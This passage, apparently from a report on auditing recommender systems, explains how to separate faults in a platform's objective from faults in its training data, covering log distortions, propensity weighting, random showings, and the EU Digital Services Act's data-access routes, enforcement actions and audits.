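The loop accounts for about 3 or 4 points of the growth, depending on which twin the auditor uses. Newer data account for about 1 point, which may be chance because the twins differ from each other by at least that much. A real test would need more than two twins if the difference between them were this close to the size of the effect.

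The same design can test other changes, such as a copy with more dimensions or one that picks 5% of the items it shows at random, with everything else unchanged. To limit the number of people exposed to a worse feed, the platform can first retrain each copy on old logs and drop any whose recommendations hardly differ from the current model's. This screening suits a change in model size better than a change in exploration, whose benefits appear only after the system has collected new data. During the live test, the platform should stop any copy that exceeds a preset limit on harmful exposure.

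Freezing a model today shows only what further retraining would add, because the frozen copy has already learned from years of behaviour influenced by recommendations. Even if the harmful share stays at 10% for every copy, the feedback loop may have produced most of that 10% before the test began. To estimate the loop's past contribution, the platform would have to train two new copies from scratch, one on reactions to randomly chosen videos and one on the same number of ordinary records, and compare them.

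## Testing for faults in the platform's training data

A platform can retrain its model carefully and still get bad predictions if its logs misrepresent what users like. Some logs contain errors, and others are accurate but one-sided because users could react only to what the recommender showed them. An auditor with access to the logs can look for traces of both kinds of data-collection artifact.

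### What distorts the logs

The largest gap in any log is how users would have responded to items the recommender never showed them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Users randomly assigned to this campaign spent 14.75% more time on late-night viewing and 2.18% more time on the app overall, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The researchers attribute it to missing data: the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and the campaign filled that gap. The videos may also have given people a new taste for celebrities, which would produce much the same viewing data.

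Position distorts the records too, because people look at the top of a list first. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) gives the usual model:

chance of a click = chance that the item suits the user × chance that the user looks at that position

Suppose a video suits 40% of users but appears where only 25% of them look, so 10% click on it. Another suits 20% but appears where 90% look, so 18% click on it. A model that ignores position will rank the worse video higher. A platform can measure the effect of position by swapping items at random. Without random swaps, the evidence is ambiguous. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth recommendation than the first, but the top items may also have been better.

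*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that click rates become a misleading measure of satisfaction when every video plays automatically, so platforms rely on viewing time. But the same viewing time can come from enjoyment, passive watching or inattention, as Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a Google paper on YouTube Shorts. Viewing time also depends on the video's length. Ranking by seconds watched favours long videos, and ranking by the share watched favours short ones.

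Explicit complaints are clearer but rare. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, examined a month of records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Only about 29% of users pressed "do not recommend" or "report", and more than 95% of those users flagged less than 1% of what they saw. Flagged videos had the same distribution of viewing time as the rest, so a model trained on viewing time would be unlikely to detect them. About 8% of the users who flagged videos later saw one of those videos again.

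The log can also contain complaints that don't affect the feed. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports users' concerns that TikTok responds poorly when they skip videos or press "not interested". The ranking formula may give the button too little weight, the model may have too few examples to predict who will press it, or the earlier stage that shortlists candidates may ignore it. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023) notes that shortlisting models often learn only from positive reactions. Repairing the log might help with the shortage of examples, but it would not fix the other two problems.

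Surveys collect answers directly from people, but miss many of those an auditor most wants to hear from. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside a product, and the survey was more likely to reach active users. Someone who left a platform because of distressing videos would not see such a survey. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used customer service chat logs to predict the ratings of customers who gave none, and found that most of them were probably dissatisfied.

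Fake accounts add reactions that no viewer had. If 300 of 1,000 people finish a video and 200 fake accounts also play it to the end, the recorded finish rate rises from 30% to 42%.

| Distortion | Trace in the records | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Items never shown | Predictions are less accurate for rarely shown items | Show some items at random |
| Position | The same item gets more clicks higher up | Swap positions at random |
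| Autoplay | Many complete plays come from idle sessions | Compare plays with survey answers |
| Rare complaints | Flagged videos have high predicted viewing times | Ask a random sample of viewers about them |
| Missing survey answers | People who answer use the app differently from those who don't | Follow up non-respondents and former users |
| Fake accounts | Bursts of reactions come from accounts with similar histories | Retrain without the suspect accounts |

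### Learning from snap decisions

A log can also mislead even when it records real choices accurately, if people chose too quickly for their choices to reflect what they want. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this with 981 people who each chose four films to watch. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

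With plenty of time, people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name of the person recommending it suggested someone of their own group. When rushed, they were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the other ranked them about one place higher. Both had the same objective and training method, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data.

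A second experiment, on 753 white men, is harder to interpret. It found no significant favouritism in the men's choices, and the estimate was slightly smaller for rushed choices than for unhurried ones. Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices favoured the men's own group by 3.3 places, and the one trained on unhurried choices favoured it by 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages away much of the noise in individual choices, and that sorting by predicted clicks can turn small differences into large ones. This may explain why both recommenders were biased, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased.

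The researchers also audited Facebook, asking 662 American users how much they wanted to see each friend's post near the top of their News Feed. Facebook placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted equally. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, "People You May Know", and the margin of error ruled out an effect larger than about 0.19 places. Users said they decided more carefully about friends than about posts, so the difference fits the theory. In India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed effect was 1.11 places among 200 users. The friend suggestions again showed no significant bias, but with so few users the audit could have missed an effect of up to 0.84 places.

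The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence about data than the laboratory one, because the two Facebook systems differ in much more than how quickly people decide. The researchers acknowledge this. They also measured preferences differently for each system, asking users how much they wanted to see a post but how familiar they were with a suggested friend.

### Reweighting the log

If a log contains too much of one kind of item, an auditor can give each record a weight to compensate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) proposed this for training and evaluating recommenders. The method, inverse propensity weighting, estimates what would have happened under a different way of choosing items:

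estimate = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ ÷ pᵢ) × yᵢ

Here n is the number of impressions, or showings. The logged propensity pᵢ is the system's probability of showing that item, and qᵢ is the probability that the alternative system would have shown it. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the user complained and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a platform logs 1,000 impressions. Type H videos account for 800 of them and draw 80 complaints, and type N videos account for 200 and draw 4. The logged complaint rate is 84 ÷ 1,000, or 8.4%. To estimate the rate under an even split, the auditor gives each H impression a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each N impression a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5.

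(80 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 6.0%

The answer depends on accurate propensities. When platforms don't log them, researchers often guess them from each item's popularity, as *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes. If the auditor had guessed 0.7 and 0.3 here, the estimate would have been 6.4%. The propensities also have to account for the data the system had on each user. If it showed N mainly to people who rarely complain, an overall propensity of 0.2 would not reflect that, and the estimate would be too low.

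Weighting fails if the system never shows one type, because there are no records of that type to weight. If all 1,000 impressions were of H and 10% drew complaints, the complaint rate under an even split could be anything from 5%, if nobody complained about N, to 55%, if everybody did. For the same reason, weighting can't recover the opinions of people who have left. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that TikTok weights each survey answer by one divided by the predicted chance that the user would respond. A former user's chance is zero, so there is no answer to weight.

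Very small propensities cause a different problem. Suppose the system shows N once in 1,000 impressions, giving that single record a weight of 500. If the viewer doesn't complain, the estimate is about 5%, and if the viewer does, it is about 55%. With a true complaint rate of 2% for N, the estimates average 6%, which is correct, but neither possible result equals it. Capping the weight at 50 would make the estimate steadier but lower its average to 5.1%. Leaving out the rarely shown items would limit the estimate to the items that remain.

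Knowing the exact propensities does not solve this problem. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which some items had very little chance of being shown. Weighting with the true propensities cut the effective sample size to 5.3% of the records, and the error was more than twice that of a simpler method that adjusted only for each user's average behaviour.

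Platforms with huge catalogues seldom log propensities for every item they show, because calculating them takes a lot of computation. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose logging one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one shown. Suppose the shown video had a probability of 0.00002 and the other 0.00001. Within the pair, their chances were two-thirds and one-third, so the shown video gets a weight of 1.5 instead of 50,000. An auditor could use such pairs to estimate how showing distressing videos instead of calm ones affects complaints. The estimate would also include the effects of anything else that tends to differ between the two kinds of video, such as length or creator.

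### Showing items at random

The best-known public record of randomly shown items is *KuaiRand*, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) collected from the video app Kuaishou. Each time the app prepared a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Over about two weeks in 2022, this produced nearly 1.2 million random showings to 27,285 people, who did not know about the experiment. The researchers removed bots beforehand and recorded 12 kinds of reaction, including viewing time and "hate".

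Zhang and colleagues used these records to compare random showings of 5,486 videos with the recommender's showings of the same videos to the same 12,472 users. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13.3% when it appeared at random. The order of the categories changed less, with seven of the ten most watched the same in both sets of records.

A recommender is supposed to find the people who will watch each video, so the gap of 20 percentage points is not in itself a fault. To find one, the auditor can compare predicted with actual finish rates, as when testing an objective, but using only the random showings. If people shown a video at random finish it much less often than the model predicts, the model has probably learned from an unrepresentative log.

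Random showings can also correct ordinary records. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the random and ordinary figures for each category in late April, then subtracted it from the ordinary figures for early May. This cut the average error from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. The correction applied only to returning users and to videos already in the pool, and nobody tested whether it would last for months.

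Studying rare harms takes far more random data than KuaiRand contains. If one video in 1,000 in the pool concerned self-harm, about 1,200 of KuaiRand's random showings would be of such videos. If viewers reported one in 1,000 of those showings, the auditor would have about one report to analyse. A platform also can't responsibly show self-harm videos to teenagers at random, so for the worst material an auditor may have to rely on surveys or expert reviewers.

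Newer work offers less intrusive tests. *ACT* (2025) describes a recommender that, for a small fraction of requests, picks two candidates at random and displays them prominently. Engineers can then check which of the two a new ranking formula would have preferred and how users reacted. The RecFlow dataset includes items that users never saw, from every stage of the recommendation process, and *DUET* (2025) calls it the only public dataset of this kind. An auditor can use such records to find where an item was dropped, but not how users would have reacted to it.

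A large dataset cannot replace one in which videos were shown at random. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released more than 40 billion interactions from 10 million users of the Russian platform VK. If a recommender chose every video, even that many records would not show how people would have responded to the videos it didn't choose.

The platform should keep the random showings out of its ordinary training data during a test. Otherwise the showings could change the recommender the auditor is trying to measure, as the sleep campaign seems to have done.

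### Repairing the logs and retraining

Before running the repair test, in which the platform corrects its logs and retrains the model, the auditor has to decide what a correct record would be, and that decision can determine the result. In the earlier two-video example, the model gave the distressing video a 0.50 chance of being finished and the calm one 0.30. Suppose the log shows 500 complete plays of the distressing video in 1,000 showings, but 250 of those plays were on phones that people had put down. Counting these plays as unfinished gives a completion rate of 250 ÷ 1,000, or 0.25, which puts the calm video first. Deleting them from the log gives 250 ÷ 750, or 0.33, which keeps the distressing video first.

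Neither repair is obviously right, because nobody knows how many of those people would have finished the video if they had been watching, so the auditor should run both. If a repair deletes records, the auditor also needs a control model trained with the same number of records deleted at random, because having less data could itself change the feed.

Platforms that publish encouraging results from better measurement have usually changed the objective at the same time. Chang and colleagues built a model that estimates how much of a viewer's behaviour can be predicted from the video's length, the session and the user's habits, and separates that from the part that may reflect real preference. In a 14-day experiment on YouTube Shorts, the model raised the main measure of viewers' enjoyment by 2.67%. But the model also replaced an earlier scoring stage and supplied new inputs to the ranking formula,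 so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better measurement.

Yu and colleagues report that launching TikTok's survey model reduced user reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The launch added the predicted survey answers to the ranking score, each with its own weight, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of the training data. To test the data alone, TikTok could have kept those weights fixed and compared models trained with and without the correction for people who didn't answer the survey.

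### Tracing a prediction back to its records

A log with billions of records is too large to inspect by hand, so an auditor needs a way to decide which records to repair. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change without a particular training example. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which calculates how a tiny change in one example's weight would affect the finished model. Other methods train several models on random subsets of the data and combine their estimates.

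If the training records that contribute most to a high prediction for a distressing video come mainly from idle phones or a cluster of new accounts, the auditor knows to repair those records first. The auditor can then retrain the model to test whether they caused the harm.

The shortcut is seriously limited for recommenders, because a record affects what the system shows next as well as what the model learns. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes the effect of removing a record's influence and replaying the rest of the log from the effect of removing it and letting the system collect new data. Rege proves that replay generally can't reveal the second effect, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs.

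In the feedback-loop example from the simulation section, four finishes among the distressing video's first ten viewers led the recommender to show it another 1,000 times, and about 300 of those showings ended in a finish. Deleting three of the four early finishes from the completed log lowers the video's estimated finish rate only from 0.301 to 0.299, which makes them look irrelevant. If those three had been missing from the start, the estimate would have been one in seven, or 0.14, against 0.20 for the calm video, and the calm video would have received the 1,000 showings.

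Rege shows that logged data can identify the full effect if the model influences later data only through known probabilities of choosing each item, and if the log covers the choices that the altered model would have made. Inverse propensity weighting needs nearly the same conditions, so a platform that logs propensities makes both methods possible.

### Is the choice of signals part of the objective?

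All these tests assume that someone has already decided what the log should record. A critic could object that this decision is part of choosing the objective, as in the earlier case of a platform that records only engagement. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe such systems as predicting one thing while their designers hope for another. The app's interface also affects what the log records. On Kuaishou, flagging a video takes several steps, which De Toni and colleagues suggest may be one reason so few people do it.

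The objection holds for the choice of which signals to collect, but not for errors within a signal. Fake accounts and failed recordings make a log wrong by the platform's own standard, whatever its objective. In less clear cases, the auditor can compare the records with the platform's definition of the signal. Suppose a video plays to the end on a phone nobody is watching. If Kuaishou or YouTube defined a "complete play" as a video reaching its end, the record would be accurate, and treating it as a sign of interest would be a fault in the objective. If the definition were "the user watched to the end", the same record would be false.

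The biased choices in the study by Agan and colleagues can point to either a wrong objective or a fault in the training data, depending on what the platform uses them to predict. If a platform's users always choose in a hurry, a model trained on hurried choices will predict their clicks accurately, and the fault is in the objective, which rewards those clicks. If the platform uses the same records to predict what people will choose when they have time to think, the predictions will be wrong because the training data came from the wrong situation.

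## What data each test needs and how auditors can get it

Most tests that can separate a wrong objective from a training or data fault need records that only the platform holds. An auditor does best to choose the test first and then ask for only the data it needs.

| Test | Least data needed | Who can obtain it | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Recorded feeds from several matched accounts per persona, with hand-checked labels | Anyone, unless the platform bans the accounts | The whole system's response to a behaviour or displayed trait |
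| Donated data | Dated viewing records and, ideally, a recording of what the feed offered | Researchers with willing users | No single cause, but it shows what real users received |
| Replayed histories | Real histories long enough to train an account and replay the rest | Researchers with a panel or donors | The gap between users' present choices and what recommendations alone would give them |
| Ranking experiments | Random assignment, the same candidates under both formulas, the model's predictions, and a dated list of other changes | The platform; outsiders can only reorder the posts that a feed delivers | The objective, if only the formula changes and the predictions are accurate |
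| Simulation | Lists shown and choices made, in order, and the retraining schedule | Anyone with the logs; public datasets allow a rough version | Whether a training process could cause the harm, not whether it did |
| Retraining | Training records, model code and settings, and, for feedback loops, separate copies on live traffic | The platform, or a regulator that obtains access | The training process, and chance differences between runs |
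| Log correction | Raw logs, the definition of each signal, logged propensities and some randomly shown items | The platform, or a regulator that obtains access | Faults in the platform's training data |

Tests that use automated accounts, donated data or replayed histories need nothing from inside the company. For the other tests, EU law offers several ways to get the data, but those that give the most access are open to the fewest people.

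### Public data for researchers

Article 40(12) of the DSA obliges very large platforms to give researchers data that is already public on their services, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks. Both universities and non-profit groups can qualify. Platforms apply these conditions differently. Conference notes on Snurblog from March 2026 report that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

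Access to public data doesn't give auditors experiment results, ranking weights, propensities or training data. A public post with its view count doesn't show who saw it or why the system chose it. Auditors can use such data to estimate the supply of harmful videos if the data is reasonably complete.

In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how complete this access is. Meta and TikTok meet the obligation mainly through research interfaces, which let approved researchers query a database of posts. Bekavac and Mayer ran an automated account on TikTok's "For You" feed from July to November 2024, around the US election, and another on Instagram's "Explore" feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. The accounts engaged mainly with political content. In more than 200 hours of scrolling, a program saved over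 4,000 posts, along with everything the platforms sent to the browser. Bekavac and Mayer then compared these records with the data available through the research interfaces.

By their count, researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure is out of date because it is based on a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta lowered that threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Under the current rule, 2.5% of the same posts would be missing.

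Much of the TikTok loss seems to come from posts that were no longer public. Bekavac and Mayer checked the posts on three dates, more than three months after the collection ended, and found that 17.7% to 23.3% were deleted or otherwise unavailable. Depending on the date, 32.5% to 42.0% of the unavailable posts had been popular, with more than 100,000 plays.

TikTok's interface also leaves out creators under 18, who made only 0.64% of these election posts but could make up much more of a feed about school or teenage life. Both interfaces leave out livestreams and the short-lived posts called Stories.

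The interfaces also omit details about the posts they do include. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields and the research interface offered 100. Judging by their names, the missing fields include moderation decisions and signs that Instagram had limited a post's distribution. An auditor might be able to use these fields to show that a moderation rule, not the ranking model, had moved the post. For TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer cite a July 2023 comparison by other researchers that found 186 fields on the website and 32 in the research interface.

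Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week is a further obstacle. The automated accounts each saw 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour, or 1,400 to 2,100 a week. If each post needs its own query, the limit is too low to cover even one user's feed.

### How missing records create or hide a finding

Data from research interfaces, like donated records, can understate harm because platforms remove harmful posts. Older data is missing more of these posts, which can produce a false trend. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 videos in January and 1,000 in March, and 100 of them are harmful each month. By the end of March, when an auditor queries the research interface, the platform has removed 60 of January's harmful videos but only 20 of March's. The auditor finds 40 harmful videos out of 940 for January, or 4.3%, and 80 out of 980 for March, or 8.2%. The auditor would report that the harmful share had nearly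 doubled, although it was 10% in both months.

The same losses can hide an improvement. If 200 of January's videos had been harmful, 80 of them would have remained among 880 videos, or 9.1%. A platform that had halved the harmful share by March would appear to have barely reduced it. Both errors come from how the auditor's data was collected.

Recording feeds as they appear avoids the problem of missing posts. It also lets the auditor measure what share of posts disappear and correct for the loss. If recorded feeds show that 40% of January's harmful videos survive until the end of March, an auditor who finds 40 of those videos then can divide by 0.4 to recover the original 100.

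The terms of the research interfaces make it harder to keep evidence. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that have become unavailable, and Meta sends lists of posts to delete. An auditor who complies may be unable to repeat the analysis later.

### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. To get this data for a specific project, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that helps enforce the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. This is usually Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that applicants must belong to a research organisation, promise to publish their results free of charge, and first consider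 whether public data would be enough.

If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. According to *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026), the platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would create serious security risks or expose confidential information. The platform has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within 15 days.

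The European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation it adopted in July 2025. Researchers apply through a central portal, describe the data they want, explain why they need it and say how they will protect it. Examples in the act's introductory recitals include users' exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Auditors can therefore request experiment results and some training data. The examples do not include ranking weights or propensities, but the list is open-ended, so an auditor could still ask for them.

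Auditors can't easily ask for data without knowing what exists. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called these superficial in a September 2026 keynote, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

Applicants must also show that the data and the period it covers are "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the phrase. A narrow reading would favour small requests for named items. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue for a broad reading that includes system-level data, which describes how a whole platform operates over a given period. They cite a study by Faverjon and Ramaciotti, in which recommender models learned users' political leanings from their choice of news outlets alone. A researcher who asked a platform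 using such a model for its records of users' political opinions would get nothing, although the model had in effect learned them. Botero Arcila and colleagues add that some harms exist only at the level of a population. A person is polarised only in relation to other people, so a sample of posts chosen by keyword can't show how polarised a platform's users are.

Botero Arcila and colleagues make a strong argument for broad access in studies of polarisation, but they accept that it may be less necessary when researchers can define the risk in advance. In the self-harm scenario, an auditor who suspects a fault in the training data could request one month's propensities, positions and reactions for every showing of the labelled self-harm videos and of a random sample of other videos. The test uses every item, so the request should satisfy even a narrow reading of the access rules. For less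 certain cases, Botero Arcila and colleagues suggest letting researchers look over the data in a secure setting before deciding what to request, and revise their requests as they learn more.

Early applicants have found the procedure demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected the following February. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including its justification for the data and time frames. Their team, from two Dutch universities, could not prove that its members were eligible researchers because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers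 and its data protection and security officers from the start.

Few universities can easily provide that much support. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding but need funding to complete the application for data.

The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says that 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator in 2025 planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened. Weller said in mid-September that the coordinators had approved none.

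### What regulators can demand

Under Article 40(1) of the DSA, the Commission and the coordinator where the platform is based can require any data they need to check compliance. Article 40(3) also obliges platforms to explain to these regulators the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. According to recital 96, the data may include the accuracy and testing of these systems and, where appropriate, training data and algorithms. An explanation is only the company's account, so a regulator should also request records that could contradict it. For example, if a platform says it ranks for satisfaction, the regulator can ask for the weights in use and the experiment results that led engineers to choose them.

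The Commission has stronger powers over very large platforms. Article 67 lets it make binding demands for information, and it can fine companies that give incorrect or incomplete answers. Under Article 69, it can inspect a company's premises and require the company to give access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain them. Article 72 lets it monitor a platform by ordering access to databases and algorithms, requiring the company to keep documents, and appointing outside experts. An order to keep documents could preserve a full history of the ranking weights, and the experts could include researchers able to design a retraining test.

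| Route | Who can use it | Experiment results | Ranking weights | Propensities | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | No | No | No | No |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Yes | Arguably | Arguably, if logged | In part |
| Articles 40(1) and 40(3) | The Commission and the coordinator where the platform is based | Yes | Yes | If logged | Yes |
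| Articles 67, 69 and 72 | The Commission | Yes | Yes | If logged | Yes |

Regulators can't use these powers to recover propensities that the platform never recorded, and none of these articles expressly lets them order a new ranking experiment. A company might agree to run one as part of a settlement. A platform can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

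Britain gives its regulator comparable powers but does less for researchers. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand information from platforms and remotely watch their algorithms operate. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create an access scheme for researchers, but does not itself give researchers a right to data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work, such as the time limits Meta has agreed to in the United States. She is the lead author of a report for a British taskforce on data access.

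### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. The Commission approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan includes researchers' access, according to *L'Ue accetta il piano di X dopo la multa da 120 milioni* (2026), from the Italian news aggregator Zazoom Social News. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

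In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. On 30 November 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but these do not cover researchers' access to data (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*).

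All three cases concern public data, so even if the Commission wins them, researchers will not obtain the weights or logs needed to identify a cause.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Privacy is the platforms' strongest objection to sharing detailed records. A month of viewing can reveal that someone has an eating disorder, and removing the person's name may not hide their identity, since few people watch exactly the same videos. Weller fairly criticizes platforms for calling their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to customers, but this inconsistency does not make the records safe to share.

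The usual solution is a secure room, physical or virtual, where researchers can analyse records without taking them away. This protects users, but its rules can prevent the test. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta and TikTok often require prior approval of researchers' code, review results before export, and restrict linking the records to other data. An auditor who can't link survey answers to viewing records can't check whether a model predicts satisfaction accurately, so the auditor should get permission to link them when negotiating access.

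Platforms also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help spammers manipulate the ranking. Recital 97 of the DSA partly answers this by stating that companies' commercial interests should not lead them to refuse data necessary for the research. The objection is weak for ranking weights, which contain no personal data and which X has already published. Spammers would gain nothing if a regulator saw another platform's weights in confidence. Researchers have to publish their results, but they could report, for example, that halving the weight on replies reduced the harmful share from 20% to 12% without revealing the weight.

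Platforms can also protect users and secrets by sharing only summaries. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the lack of a legal definition of "data" by limiting it to aggregated, anonymous and predefined datasets. Such datasets may be enough to report the result of an experiment, but auditors can't use them to correct a log, because that requires finding the individual showings that the platform recorded wrongly.

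Some platforms prefer to run the tests themselves. Pierri and colleagues describe an arrangement called "independence by permission", in which researchers propose hypotheses and the company tests them. They object that industry research often favours the industry, and cite the 2020 election studies, in which Meta's emergency ranking changes went unreported. But only the platform can run a ranking experiment across its own service or retrain its production model, so auditors who refused all company-run tests would lose the best evidence about objectives and training.

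A better arrangement would have the platform run the system and the auditor control the rest of the test. The auditor would fix the groups, outcomes and analysis code in advance, and the platform would supply a dated list of every other change it made during the test. The auditor could also include automated accounts or volunteers among the users in the experiment without identifying them to the platform. After the test, the platform would disclose which accounts had received which formula, and the auditor could compare its own recordings of the feeds with the reported results. If the platform reported that the new formula had cut harmful videos by half but the recordings showed no difference, the auditor would have grounds to ask for the raw logs.

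## What official audits have attributed so far, and the TikTok case

The DSA holds platforms accountable for the risks their recommenders create, but it does not classify those risks by technical cause. Auditors have mostly checked whether platforms followed a proper process for managing risk. In its case against TikTok, the European Commission comes much closer to blaming the recommender's objective.

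### What the law requires

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess each year the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 requires them to mitigate the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

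"Design" covers the ranking weights and features such as autoplay. "Functioning" covers what the running system does, including errors the model has learned and faults in the logs. "Use" covers users' own demand and fake accounts created to manipulate the ranking. These terms do not separate causes neatly, because a feedback loop falls under all three. Engineers choose the retraining schedule, the model learns from its own recommendations, and users supply the reactions.

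The law also has a different purpose from a technical diagnosis. A platform has to deal with a systemic risk whether it comes from design, functioning or use, so proving that users wanted the harmful videos would not end its duties. A misspecified objective is also not a breach in itself. A platform might comply if it found the fault and effectively reduced the harm without correcting the objective. It could also break Article 34 by never checking for risks, even if its feed harmed nobody.

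According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, the audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the DSA sets no specific thresholds for meeting these standards. The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as relying on "self-incrimination", because platforms must explain how their own services are dangerous. It argues that legislation or guidance should have spelled out the risks. Its complaint is partly justified for repeated exposure, since the law does not specify how many similar videos in a row are too many. Regulators publish a yearly overview of risks and mitigation practices, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the first one largely a "descriptive compilation".

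### What the independent audits tested

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in 2024. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 and found that the auditors mostly treated Articles 34 and 35 as procedural, checking whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. A platform with a harmful objective could pass such a check if its documentation was in order.

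Auditors came closer to examining the recommenders themselves under Articles 27 and 38, which cover opting out of personalisation and require platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters. The table draws on *Beyond the Checkbox* and Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*.

| Service | How the auditor tested users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
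| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest | Read model documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of recommenders and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| TikTok | Could not assess all the changes made to the recommenders during the year |
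| X | Planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to run them |

Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust, and it is the only one in the table that clearly changed something and looked at the resulting feed. But the auditors reported that the options had an influence without measuring its size. Unless they also compared feeds without changing the options, they couldn't tell the effect of a setting from the ordinary variation between two visits. Even a well-controlled version would test only the whole system's response, as tests with automated accounts do.

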